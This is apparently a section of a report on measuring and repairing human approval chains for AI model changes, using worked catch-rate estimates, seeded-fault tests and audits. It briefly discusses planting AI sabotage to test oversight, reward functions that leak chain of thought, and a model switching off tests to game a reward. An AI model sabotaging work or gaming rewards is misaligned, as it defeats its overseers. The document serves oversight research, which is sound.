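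Accounts differ on why the managers went ahead. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management changed its position at NASA's urging, to accommodate a major customer. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), argued that nobody knowingly broke the rules to meet a schedule. She argued that NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to accept O-ring damage as normal because earlier flights had survived it. Both explanations could be partly true. If the commission is right, signers need protection from the customer. A fixed limit set in advance would help more if Vaughan is right, because independent signers with the same history might have approved the launch too.

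### Change approval boards

Some companies assign approval to people outside the author's team, who may find it easier to refuse. In software, the approver is often a change approval board, a group of managers and specialists that reviews proposed changes before they take effect.

The best-known research on such boards comes from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), which surveys people who build and run software. *Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, compared teams that needed outside approval for every change, teams that needed it only for high-risk changes, teams that relied on review by colleagues, and teams with no approval process.

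Teams that needed outside approval released software less often, took longer to get a change to users, and took longer to restore service after a failure. Outside approval was not correlated with the share of changes that failed. The authors concluded that it was worse than having no approval process at all. DORA's 2019 report also found no evidence that more formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes, and organisations with a formal approval process were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers.

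Boards may stop few faults because their members usually know less about the code than the author's colleagues do and have little time for each change. Waiting for a meeting also encourages teams to combine many changes into one large release, which is harder to check and repair. A board might therefore stop some faults and cause about as many others.

But these results are weaker than they sound. DORA surveyed people about their own teams and did not randomly assign boards to teams. Companies with fragile systems or a history of failures may be more likely to set up a board, which could hide a real benefit. Respondents also reported their failure rate in broad bands, the lowest being 0% to 15%, so a team whose board cut failures from 12% to 6% would have given the same answer before and after.

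The surveys also covered ordinary software, where most failures show up quickly and a team can undo the change. DORA's preferred alternative, making small changes and repairing them fast, depends on both conditions. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in a day but could not undo the conversations people had already had with the new one. A company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back.

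A board may still be worthwhile for rare and irreversible decisions. A two-week wait is a heavy burden on a team that makes 20 changes a day, but a small one on a company that releases a major model every few months. This is consistent with DORA's data, in which requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no correlation with delivery performance. Everyday edits to training code are better reviewed by a colleague who knows the code and can refuse them without calling a meeting.

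### Dishonest authors and willing partners

So far, everyone involved has wanted a good result. If an author wants to get a harmful change approved and can't bypass the second signature, they must either deceive the approver, which is easier if approvers rarely notice subtle faults, or recruit the approver, which means revealing the plan to someone who might report it.

How hard it is to recruit an approver for a dishonest change depends partly on who picks the approver. Suppose 1 in 20 colleagues would go along with such a change. If the company assigns the approver at random, the author has a 5% chance of getting a willing one. If the author can choose and knows whom to ask, the second signature adds almost no protection.

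Laboratory experiments suggest that far more than 1 in 20 partners can be willing when they share the gain. In an experiment by Weisel and Shalvi (2015), one person privately rolled a die and reported the number to a partner, who then privately rolled and reported a number too. If the reported numbers matched, each person received that number in euros; otherwise, they got nothing. Each pair played 20 rounds.

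Honest pairs would report a match about 17% of the time, but the actual pairs reported one about 82% of the time. Individuals who did both rolls alone reported a match about 55% of the time, so having a partner made people less honest. A partner who profits from a lie may feel that lying is a way of cooperating.

Matches were far less common when lying benefited only the other person, but at about 42% they were still more than twice the honest rate. Removing the second person's share of the gain therefore reduced lying a good deal, but that person still did not reliably prevent it.

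Schikora (2011) tested the four-eyes principle more directly in a bribery game, in which either one official or two acting together decided how to respond to a bribe. Requiring two officials increased corrupt behaviour. In the partners' messages to each other, arguments about profit tended to prevail over arguments about harm to others.

Leib and colleagues (2021) combined 123 samples with almost 11,000 participants and found that people in groups lied less when the stakes were lower and when their lies hurt a third party. They lied more when their partner lied, and more as the task went on. In an older bribery experiment, Abbink (2004) found that regularly changing which official dealt with which briber significantly reduced bribes, compared with keeping the same pairs.

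Honest people don't necessarily leave a dishonest partner either. Gross and colleagues (2018) let participants in a similar dice game keep or change their partner. Dishonest people looked for partners who would also lie. Honest people tended to stay with a dishonest partner and accept the money, though they did not lie themselves.

The percentages don't carry over to an AI company. The participants could lie without any risk of discovery, and the victim was usually just a research budget. An engineer who approves a harmful change is named in a log and could lose their career. The conditions are a better guide. An approver is more likely to block a harmful change if they gain nothing from approving it, know who could get hurt, and have not spent years approving the same author's work.

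Changing approvers too often weakens review, because people new to the code notice fewer problems. A reasonable compromise is to choose the approver at random from the people who know the code, rather than let the author pick.

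## Working out an estimate for one chain of approvals

With the four factors in hand, the catch rate of a particular chain is a matter of multiplication, and the hard part is choosing the inputs. Take an invented company that requires two human signatures on every model change. One signer works on the author's team and the other on a neighbouring team. Both read the same material, and either can block the change. With two signers, the formula becomes:

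catch rate = coverage × visibility × chance that at least one signer notices × acting

The company wants an estimate for two kinds of fault. Case A is a harmful line in the system prompt of a chatbot that answers health questions. To make the chatbot sound less evasive, somebody tells it not to suggest seeing a doctor unless the user asks. Case B is an error in a reward function. An edit to a helper function in another file causes a grader to receive the model's chain of thought.

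### Choosing the inputs

In this table, "measured elsewhere" means researchers measured the figure in another setting, "inferred" means it follows loosely from related evidence, and "assumed" means it is a guess.

| Input | Case A | Case B | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.95 | 0.9 | Assumed |
| Visibility | 0.9 | 0.2 | Inferred for A, assumed for B |
| Visible faults each signer misses | 40% | 60% | Measured elsewhere for A, inferred for B |
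| Dependence between signers | Moderate | Moderate | Assumed |
| Acting | 0.95 | 0.95 | Assumed |

Coverage is higher than the roughly 80% that Bodkin and colleagues found for open-source pull requests without traces of AI use, because this company's software blocks unapproved changes from being merged. Coverage is a little lower in case B because review rules are more likely to leave out the settings of a training run.

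Visibility is high in case A because anyone can see the harm by reading the line. Other bad lines are harder to spot. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction, added to the system prompt in April 2026, that limited the length of Claude Code's messages. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no problem. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and one of them showed a 3% drop. A visibility of 0.9 would be far too high for a fault like that, because a reviewer couldn't see the damage by reading the line. Visibility is set at 0.2 in case B because the leak usually starts in a file outside the change, though nobody has measured how often a reviewer would have the right file open.

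The 40% miss rate in case A fits the experiments, in which reviewers missed 48% of ordinary bugs and 35% of textbook security flaws. It is slightly low, because people miss more faults when faults are rare. The 60% miss rate in case B assumes that the company asks signers to check what each grader receives. Without that request, 75% to 95% would be more realistic.

Moderate dependence suits signers from different teams, and high dependence would suit two from the same team. By the handbook's formula, the pair then notices 81% of visible faults in case A and 61% in case B. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, tried to base the formula on data instead of judgement. For eight pairs of actions by students starting up a simulated reactor, they estimated dependence at 20% to 100%, on a scale where 14% is moderate and 50% is high.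 However, each estimate rests on only one or two students who failed at both actions. Yang and Park also assumed that a student would normally fail at an action once in 1,000 attempts. If the students were more error-prone than that, much of the apparent dependence would disappear. The results are too uncertain to replace the formula, but they are a good reason to try high dependence as well.

The figure for acting is probably the most optimistic. *Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2023) examined 539 security defects that reviewers had pointed out in four open-source projects. Developers resolved 66% of them, or 71% excluding those the reviewer suggested ignoring. They resolved 81% when the reviewer proposed a specific solution and 60% when the reviewer only mentioned the defect. The most common stated reason for leaving a defect unresolved was that it wasn't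 worth fixing at the time. A signer whose approval is compulsory should do better than this, but 0.95 is still a guess.

### The result

Here is what happens to 1,000 faults of each kind:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the signers | 950 | 900 |
| Show in the material | 855 | 180 |
| At least one signer notices | 689 | 109 |
| A signer stops the change | 654 | 104 |

The catch rate is about 65% for the harmful line and about 10% for the wiring error. Inattention explains only a small part of the difference. In case B, the signers overlook 71 faults they could have seen, and another 720 never appear in what they read.

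### Comparing remedies for the wiring error

Suppose the company wants to catch more wiring errors. These are the results of changing one thing at a time:

| Change | Catch rate in case B |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Make the two signers fully independent | 11% |
| Send every change to the signers | 12% |
| Add a third signer with the same material and the same dependence | 13% |
| Cut each signer's miss rate from 60% to 40% | 14% |
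| Add a third signer who also reads what the grader receives | 33% |
| Raise visibility to 0.8 for both signers | 41% |

Even if the two signers noticed every visible fault, they would catch only 17% of all faults. The 33% is based on the assumptions that 80% of the faults show in the grader's inputs and that the third signer, like the others, notices 40% of the faults in view. The third signer helps mainly by looking at different material. Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, argues that people's errors occur together because of shared conditions, rather than because one error leads to the next. Here, the shared condition is the incomplete page that both signers read.

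To raise visibility, the company could write a program that runs a few trial episodes whenever code that feeds a grader changes, and attaches the exact text the grader received to the pull request. How close this would come to 0.8 is unknown. *TTrace* (2025) is somewhat encouraging. It describes a tool that looks for silent bugs, errors that spoil a model's training without stopping it. The tool found all 11 known bugs that the researchers had reproduced from two open-source projects, plus three new ones. But these were errors in how the training software computes or passes on numbers, and a grader can compute everything correctly even when it receives the wrong text.

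Letting reviewers see more of the code can help them catch a fault, but it isn't always enough. Another bug in Anthropic's Claude Code, which kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, got past several human and automated reviews. When Anthropic later repeated the AI review with the surrounding code repositories included, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 still missed it.

There is less evidence from real projects that adding signers helps. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) found no significant link between the number of reviewers and whether code review at the Chromium OS project caught a security flaw. Reviewers were more likely to miss flaws in changes that spanned more directories. The study was observational, so extra reviewers may have helped on difficult changes even though the data didn't show it.

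### When a third signer would be the better choice

Raising visibility from 0.2 to 0.8 multiplies the catch rate by 4. Adding the third signer raises the share of visible faults noticed from 61% to 74%, which multiplies the catch rate by only 1.22, slightly less than raising visibility from 0.2 to 0.25 would. Neither of these two main remedies changes coverage or acting, so those two factors don't affect which remedy helps more.

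Adding a third signer who is as good as the other two and reads the same material multiplies the catch rate by at most 1.5. The gain approaches that limit when the signers are independent and each notices very little, because three signers then find about three faults for every two that two signers find. Raising visibility by more than half, for example from 0.2 to 0.35, increases the catch rate by more than a third signer can, so the company should do that first if it can, whatever the miss rate and the dependence between signers.

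When visibility is already high, adding a signer can instead help more than improving visibility. In case A, perfect visibility would raise the catch rate from 65% to 73%, and a third signer would raise it to 74%. The difference is too small to matter, but it shows why the remedy for a wiring error may not be right for a system prompt.

More material could also overwhelm the signers. If visibility rose to 0.8 but the pair then noticed only 18% of visible faults instead of 61%, the third signer would have been the better choice. That drop would be extreme for a page of grader input, but it is easier to imagine if the company attached 200 pages of transcripts to every pull request.

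### Low, middle and high values

Every input is uncertain, so the company should also check how much each one affects the result. Each row of the next table varies one input and keeps the others at their middle values. The low value is the one that gives the lower catch rate.

| Input | Case A: low / middle / high | Catch rate | Case B: low / middle / high | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.7 / 0.95 / 0.99 | 48–68% | 0.7 / 0.9 / 0.98 | 8–11% |
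| Visibility | 0.5 / 0.9 / 0.98 | 36–71% | 0.05 / 0.2 / 0.5 | 3–26% |
| Each signer's miss rate | 65% / 40% / 35% | 44–69% | 80% / 60% / 40% | 6–14% |
| Dependence | High / moderate / low | 58–67% | High / moderate / low | 9–11% |
| Acting | 0.65 / 0.95 / 0.99 | 45–68% | 0.65 / 0.95 / 0.99 | 7–11% |

Visibility clearly accounts for most of the spread in case B, where its high value gives ten times the catch rate of its low one. This is because so little is known about visibility that any reasonable range for it is wide. The formula doesn't give it special weight, since a 10% increase in coverage, visibility or acting raises the catch rate by 10% in each case. In case A, visibility still has the widest range, but the ranges for acting and the miss rate are nearly as wide.

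With every input at its low value, the catch rate would be 11% in case A and 0.6% in case B. With every input at its high value, it would be 83% and 40%. These extremes are unlikely, though the inputs may well move together. A company in a hurry may skip more reviews, read less carefully and be more reluctant to stop a change.

I would not quote either result to the nearest percent. "Probably between a third and three quarters" is a fair summary for case A. For case B, "probably under a quarter" is about as much as the inputs support.

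### Faults that get through in a year

A catch rate doesn't tell the company how many faults to expect. For that it also needs the number of changes and the share of them that are faulty. The numbers in this table are invented:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per year | 500 | 2,000 |
| Share with this fault | 2% | 1% |
| Faults per year | 10 | 20 |
| Caught | 6.5 | 2 |
| Get through | 3.5 | 18 |

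Raising visibility to 0.8 would quadruple the catch rate but cut the number of wiring errors that get through by only a third, from 18 a year to about 12.

The fault rate can be as uncertain as the catch rate. The ten open-source projects mentioned earlier had about one known vulnerable change in 650 review requests, or 0.15%. By contrast, *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) estimates that about 17% of patches (proposed fixes) written by coding agents for the web framework Django failed a stricter set of tests after passing the usual ones. For 2,000 changes, these rates would mean 3 faults or more than 300. Part of the gap comes from different definitions of a fault. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches in Shen and colleagues' sample, the stricter test checked behaviour that the task may not have required.

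Clinton writes that Anthropic's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If the invented company made eight times as many training changes at the same fault rate, 143 wiring errors would get through each year. To keep the number at 18, the company would have to raise its catch rate from 10% to 89%.

### Mistakes that spoil an estimate

In case B, assuming that signers notice faults independently raises the estimate only from 10.4% to 10.9%. The error is much larger if the analyst first works out what one signer catches and then treats those catches as independent. With a visibility of 0.2 and a 40% chance of noticing, one signer catches 8% of the faults that arrive, and ten independent signers at 8% each would catch 57%. But 80% of the faults don't show in the material, so no number of signers reading it could catch more than 20%. The analyst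 has to combine the signers' chances of noticing first, then multiply by visibility once.

A single rate for all faults is just as misleading. The invented company catches 8.6 of its 30 faults a year, or 29%, but that isn't the catch rate for either harmful lines or wiring errors. If the yearly counts of the two kinds of fault were swapped, the overall rate would rise to 47% without anyone reviewing better.

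Real differences between faults can be even larger. In the data from Paul and colleagues, reviewers had found all 53 uses of functions known to be dangerous but only 9 of 81 cases of poor input checking. The researchers collected the found and missed flaws separately, so these are not true catch rates, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. AI reviewers' catch rates also vary this much between faults. In an experiment in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found every textbook bug, such as a loop that stops one step too early. In another experiment, all five AI reviews of a function with the wrong interpolation method raised some other issue and called the code correct.

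The number of rejections in the log overstates how many bad changes reviewers caught, because some rejections stop good changes. In the study by Shen and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort rejected 29 of 55 wrong patches and only 2 of 35 correct ones. Nearly all its rejections were catches, partly because most of the patches in the test were wrong. If only 2% of patches were wrong, the same reviewer would still catch about half of them, but more than four in five of its rejections would be of correct patches.

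A justified objection may also concern something minor. Mäntylä and Lassenius, in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 759 defects from industrial and student reviews and found that 75% did not affect what the software visibly does. Counts of review comments have the same weakness. Clinton reports that the share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive review comments grew from 16% to 54%. The increase may well reflect better review, but calculating a catch rate would also require the number of faults in those pull requests.

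Finally, a year without incidents is weak evidence that sign-off works. Suppose 18 wiring errors get past sign-off and each has a 5% chance of being discovered within the year. The company then has a 40% chance of discovering none of them. If it later built a detector like OpenAI's, scanned its old training runs and found 15 errors in a week, its incident count would jump even though its signers had not become any worse.

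## Testing a chain of approvals and repairing it

Almost every input to that estimate was a guess or came from another field, but a company can replace most of them with its own measurements. Financial auditors already have to test controls this way. In *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), the PCAOB, which regulates company auditors in the US, told them to test a control directly and not to conclude that it works just because they found no errors in the accounts. According to the alert, a manager's signature on a review is "little or no evidence" that the review works. Auditors should find out what information the manager used, how large a discrepancy the manager would investigate, and how the manager resolved the discrepancies that turned up.

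### Planting faults

The most direct test is to plant faults in the signers' normal work. The faults should resemble ones the company has had, such as a grader that receives the model's reasoning through a helper function. Textbook bugs are easier to plant, but they mostly measure how well reviewers find bugs of that kind. The company should count the results separately for each kind of fault.

A seeded fault must never reach users or a training run. This procedure should prevent that:

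1. A small test team outside the chain of approvals chooses a fault and asks an engineer to include it in an otherwise ordinary change, under the engineer's own name.
2. The team puts the change on a secret list before the engineer submits it. The software that merges code and starts training runs refuses anything on the list, however many people have approved it. The team tries out this block beforehand with a harmless dummy change.
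3. Once the signers have finished, the team reveals the fault and asks each of them what they looked at and what they noticed.
4. The engineer removes the fault, and the signers review the real change again.
5. The team searches the codebase for leftovers, since a colleague or a coding agent may have copied the faulty lines in the meantime.

The team can test the people who approve releases by putting a wrong number in a draft report and correcting it before the approvers decide.

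If the signers stop 12 of 20 seeded faults, their catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. If they stop 60 of 100, the interval runs from about 50% to 69%. The company would need about 80 faults before a repair and another 80 after it to have a good chance of detecting an increase in the true rate from 60% to 80%.

If the team put the faults in the changed lines, the 60% reflects whether signers noticed them and acted on them. If signers had to open another file to see the faults, it also reflects whether they opened that file. The questions in step 3 help separate these factors, because a signer who never opened the file could not have seen the fault. But signers may be less willing to admit that they noticed a fault and approved the change anyway.

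The same test can measure dependence if both signers finish their reviews even when one of them objects. If the first signer misses 8 of 20 faults and the second misses 6 of those 8, the second signer's miss rate on them is 75%. This is close to the 70% that the nuclear handbook's formula gives for high dependence, but eight faults are far too few to establish how dependent the signers are.

Deliberate sabotage is worth planting as well as honest mistakes. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose instructing an AI system to sabotage experiments or insert hidden weaknesses, then counting how many attempts the company's oversight detects. For safety, this has to happen in a sealed-off copy of the company's systems, which makes the test less realistic.

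### Lessons from airports, a crime laboratory and Linux

Many airports have long tested their screeners by occasionally adding a picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the item was a test. If it was, the screener has to inspect the bag again without the added picture. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years.

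Screeners who found more of the planted images were also more likely to find real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle past them. But screeners found only 79% of the smuggled items, less than their score on the planted images. An earlier study had found that about a third of such images looked unrealistic. Seeded faults may also be unrealistic and so may overstate a company's catch rate, particularly if somebody invents them in a hurry.

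The airport's scores also rose over the four years. The screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easy images when the average score approaches 90%. A company that does the same with its seeded faults should expect its reviewers' average score to drop afterwards, even if they are as good as before.

It takes many tests to judge one person. In the first years, the airport needed about 100 images per screener for a rough comparison and would have needed about 160 to 210 for decisions with personal consequences, such as compulsory retraining. A code reviewer who handles 20 changes a week, 3% of them with a seeded fault, would see only about 15 seeded faults in half a year. The company can therefore measure a team, but it shouldn't use the results to rank individual reviewers.

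Airports plant items partly to counter the low-prevalence effect. A catch rate measured with seeded faults may therefore hold only while the company keeps planting them. Screeners who see threats only as test images may also assume a bag is safe once they learn it contains no test. A code reviewer might relax in the same way, so the test team should never confirm during a review that a change is not a test.

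Experience outside software also shows that tests have to look like ordinary work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center plants mock cases among real ones in six sections, including firearms and toxicology. Before starting, the center studied how evidence normally reached each section so that it could imitate the process. Standard tests for forensic examiners come with unfamiliar packaging and paperwork, and *Blind testing in firearms* points out that examiners who know they are being tested may behave differently, which can inflate their accuracy. A seeded change likewise needs a believable purpose and a normal description.

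Reviewers should know that the company plants faults, but not when. University of Minnesota researchers sent deliberately faulty code to the maintainers of the Linux operating system without telling anyone there or asking permission. None of the planted code reached the main version of Linux, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*. But a senior maintainer banned the university from contributing, and Linux's advisory board had to arrange a new review of 435 of the university's past contributions, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) summarises the board's recommendations, which included working with researchers to write a guide to good practice. At a company, a senior manager should approve the tests, and nobody should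 be punished for missing a planted fault.

### Tracing past incidents

Seeded faults are limited to what the test team can think of, but past incidents can reveal others. For each incident, the company should identify the change that caused it, who approved that change, which version they approved and exactly what was on their screen or in their report. It can then work out which of the four factors let the fault through.

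Anthropic's account of three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026 contains enough detail to attempt this:

| Change | Time until reversed or fixed | What got past the approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to make answers faster | 34 days | A known trade-off that turned out to be a mistake |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 15 days | A fault that reviewers could find only with code from elsewhere |
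| A length limit in the system prompt | 4 days | A loss of quality that the chosen tests did not measure |

The last column is an inference, since Anthropic did not say who approved the changes or what they saw. Reading the changed lines more carefully would probably not have prevented any of the three problems. The bug was especially well hidden because it affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Finding the cause took more than a week.

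A company that looks only at incidents sees the defects its reviewers missed but not the ones they caught. Chan and colleagues propose a broader record for work done by AI, which a company could extend to work done by people. For a random sample of code changes, data analyses and training logs, the company would record what kind of human review each one had, how much AI helped with the review, and what defects anyone found. It would also record how severe each defect was and whether it was found during review, between review and production, or later.

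This record puts an upper limit on the catch rate. Suppose reviewers found 30 defects, testers found another 5 before production, and 15 turned up later. The reviewers caught 30 of the 50 known defects, or 60%. The true rate is lower if some defects are still undiscovered, which is likely for faults in training.

Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of such a record as low to moderate. People can disagree about what counts as a defect, particularly in research, and a "review" may be anything from a quick glance to a detailed audit, depending on the company. Chan and colleagues also expect companies to be reluctant to share the results, which could expose poor oversight. A company could still use the record to decide what to repair, even if it published nothing.

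### Random samples of what training used

Some faults cause no incident that anyone would trace. A company can look for them by drawing random training episodes and reading exactly what the reward function received in each. If 8% of episodes are faulty, as with the larger of Anthropic's accidental leaks of the chain of thought, a sample of 100 contains at least one faulty episode with a probability above 99.9%:

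1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.9998

If only 0.01% are faulty, a sample of 100 has about a 1% chance of including a faulty one, and the company would need a sample of about 30,000 to raise that chance to 95%. Finding no faults in a sample of 100 therefore shows only that the fault rate is probably below 3%.

Redwood Research thinks 100 samples would probably have revealed the larger leak if the inspector knew what to look for. It also suggests focusing some inspections on parts of training that influence the model unusually strongly, which may include the end of training.

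Sampling a few episodes from every training environment can be much better than sampling at random from the whole pool. Suppose a leak affects every episode of one small environment that supplies 0.01% of the total. A random sample of 100 episodes would almost certainly miss it, but a single episode from that environment would show it. Sampling every environment doesn't help with a fault that affects a few episodes scattered across many environments.

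Redwood also describes an automatic test that could cover far more episodes. A program takes a finished episode, changes only the model's reasoning, and has the grader score it again. If the score changes more than it does when the grader rescores an unchanged episode, the reward probably depends on the reasoning. The result can vary with the replacement text, since changing a few words might not affect the score even if adding an admission of cheating would. A company can run this test before training, when there may not yet be a representative set of episodes to sample.

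### Comprehension audits

None of these tests shows directly whether people understand what they approve. Bodkin and colleagues propose finding out by asking them, in a "comprehension audit". The auditors choose a piece of research, such as a new training method or dataset, and study it before telling the team. They then call a short-notice meeting that might last up to 90 minutes and resembles a doctoral oral exam.

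The people responsible have to explain how the work was designed, how the code behaves and why they made their choices. They need to know the results well, but they don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does, since nobody in the field fully can. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to produce answers. Each important part needs somebody on the team who can answer for it, but no one person has to know everything.

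The auditors then give one of these grades:

- **Pass:** The team showed adequate understanding, perhaps with minor gaps.
- **Conditional pass:** There is a gap in a less important area, or one that a departing colleague left behind. The team must close it by a deadline.
- **Failure:** The team lacks understanding of something important. The company must pause the release of every system that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the team has closed the gap.

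If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the same restrictions apply until it does. A team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release anything, and the company has to withdraw the affected releases.

Bodkin and colleagues calculated how many randomly chosen audits it takes to find at least one failure:

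| Share of work that would fail | 50% chance of finding a failure | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 audits | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

If a quarter of a company's work would fail an audit, 17 audits in three months would almost certainly find at least one failure. But one failure in 17 wouldn't show how common the problem is, because the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 27%. The table assumes that failures are independent and that the auditors recognise every one.

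A team could cram for the meeting. The short notice and a promise that nobody will suffer personally for a failure are meant to prevent this, but the promise removes only part of the motive, since a failure would still delay the team's release. Auditors who depend on the company for money or access may also hesitate to fail anyone. Bodkin and colleagues' strongest answer is to make outside audits compulsory and not let the company choose the auditor.

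The audit has a more basic problem as a test of sign-off. It checks whether anyone responsible for the work understands it, so a team could pass because the author answered well, even if the approver had signed without reading. A company that wants to test its approvers should question them separately and before the author speaks. Even then, an approver who understands a change may miss its faults. For example, they may correctly explain how a reward function counts failed tests but never consider that a model could switch the tests off.

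Nobody has tried comprehension audits yet. The proposed pilot would have no binding consequences and would include at least 22 audits over about three months. It would take auditors around 1,000 hours, or about 45 hours per audit, and company staff around 150 hours. One aim is to see whether two auditors who grade separately agree at least 90% of the time.

If the pilot found no gaps, either the staff understood their work or the audit couldn't detect when they didn't. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot can't show which. A seeded test might help too. Without telling the auditors, the company could send a few volunteers to explain work they had studied for only an hour and see whether they passed.

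### Which repairs to make first

The best repair depends on which factor turns out to be lowest. Until a company has measurements, this order is reasonable for faults in training:

| Repair | What it raises | Cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A technical lock on every kind of model change | Coverage | Slower urgent fixes | More and more emergency exceptions |
| 2. Automatic checks of stated rules | Visibility | Days or weeks of engineering per rule, plus upkeep | The check passes a seeded violation |
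| 3. Readable summaries of what a change does | Visibility | Computing time and more for signers to read | Signers approve without opening them |
| 4. Smaller changes and a limit on each reviewer's load | Noticing | Longer waits or more reviewers | Minutes per change keep falling |
| 5. A protected right to refuse | Acting | Some good changes wait | Signers admit to doubts only after an incident |
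| 6. One named owner per rule, and separate first judgements | Less dependence | More time per signer, and a bottleneck when the owner is away | Signers' written judgements are nearly identical |

The lock comes first because the other repairs cannot help with a change that skips review. It has to cover system prompts, training settings and data as well as code, and it should apply to the exact version that the signers approved. Visibility comes next because it was by far the lowest factor in the worked example of a wiring error. Making signers more independent comes last because it added little in that example.

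An automatic check needs a precise written rule. "Rewards must not depend on the model's reasoning" is precise enough for Redwood's test, while "the reward should be sensible" is not. Redwood's estimate of a couple of person-weeks gives some idea of the work involved. Where there is no precise rule, a summary can still show signers the effect of a change. For a system prompt, it might show answers to the same 20 questions before and after the change, side by side. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for each model whenever the Claude Code prompt changes, and has built tools that make these changes easier to review.

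The evidence for load limits, named owners and a right to refuse is only indirect. A load limit could be a weekly cap on review hours, with further changes waiting or going to someone else. Making changes smaller can hide a fault if an author splits one change into five parts that look harmless separately but cause a problem when combined. Someone should then review the combined result as well.

A right to refuse is of little use if signers have to win an argument each time they use it. A refusal should stand unless a named senior person overrules it in writing, and it should not affect the signer's performance review. The company can test this by planting faults in changes and checking how often signers who noticed a fault still approved the change.

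A named owner is responsible for one rule across all teams, such as keeping the chain of thought out of graders. With separate first judgements, each signer writes down a decision before seeing anyone else's. This takes more time, so it makes most sense for training runs and releases.

### Limiting the harm from what gets through

Even a well-repaired chain will let some faults through. Staged release and quick reversal reduce the harm each of these faults can do, though they don't raise the catch rate. In a staged release, the company gives a new model or prompt first to its own staff, then perhaps to 1% of users, and finally to everyone. If a fault takes four days to discover and only 1% of users have the new version for those four days, it does roughly 1% of the harm it would have done in a full release.

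However, a small group also produces fewer complaints, so a fault may take longer to discover. Anthropic at first found it hard to distinguish users' reports about Claude Code from normal variation in feedback, even though the changes had reached far more people than a small trial would. Comparing the 1% who get a change with a similar group on the old version would make a fault easier to detect. After the incident, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts and waiting periods for any change that might make the model less capable.

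A company can reverse a decision quickly only if it has prepared to do so. It should keep the previous model and prompt ready to use and practise switching back. During training, it can save copies of the model at intervals and record which version of the reward function each used. If it later discovers a fault in the reward function, it can return to the last copy from before the fault and repeat only the training after that. Retraining can still be very expensive, and storing the copies and running two versions side by side also cost money.

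A staged release is failing if every stage ends on its planned date regardless of what the company has learned. To prevent this, the company can decide in advance which results would stop the rollout and give one person the authority to stop it without calling a meeting.
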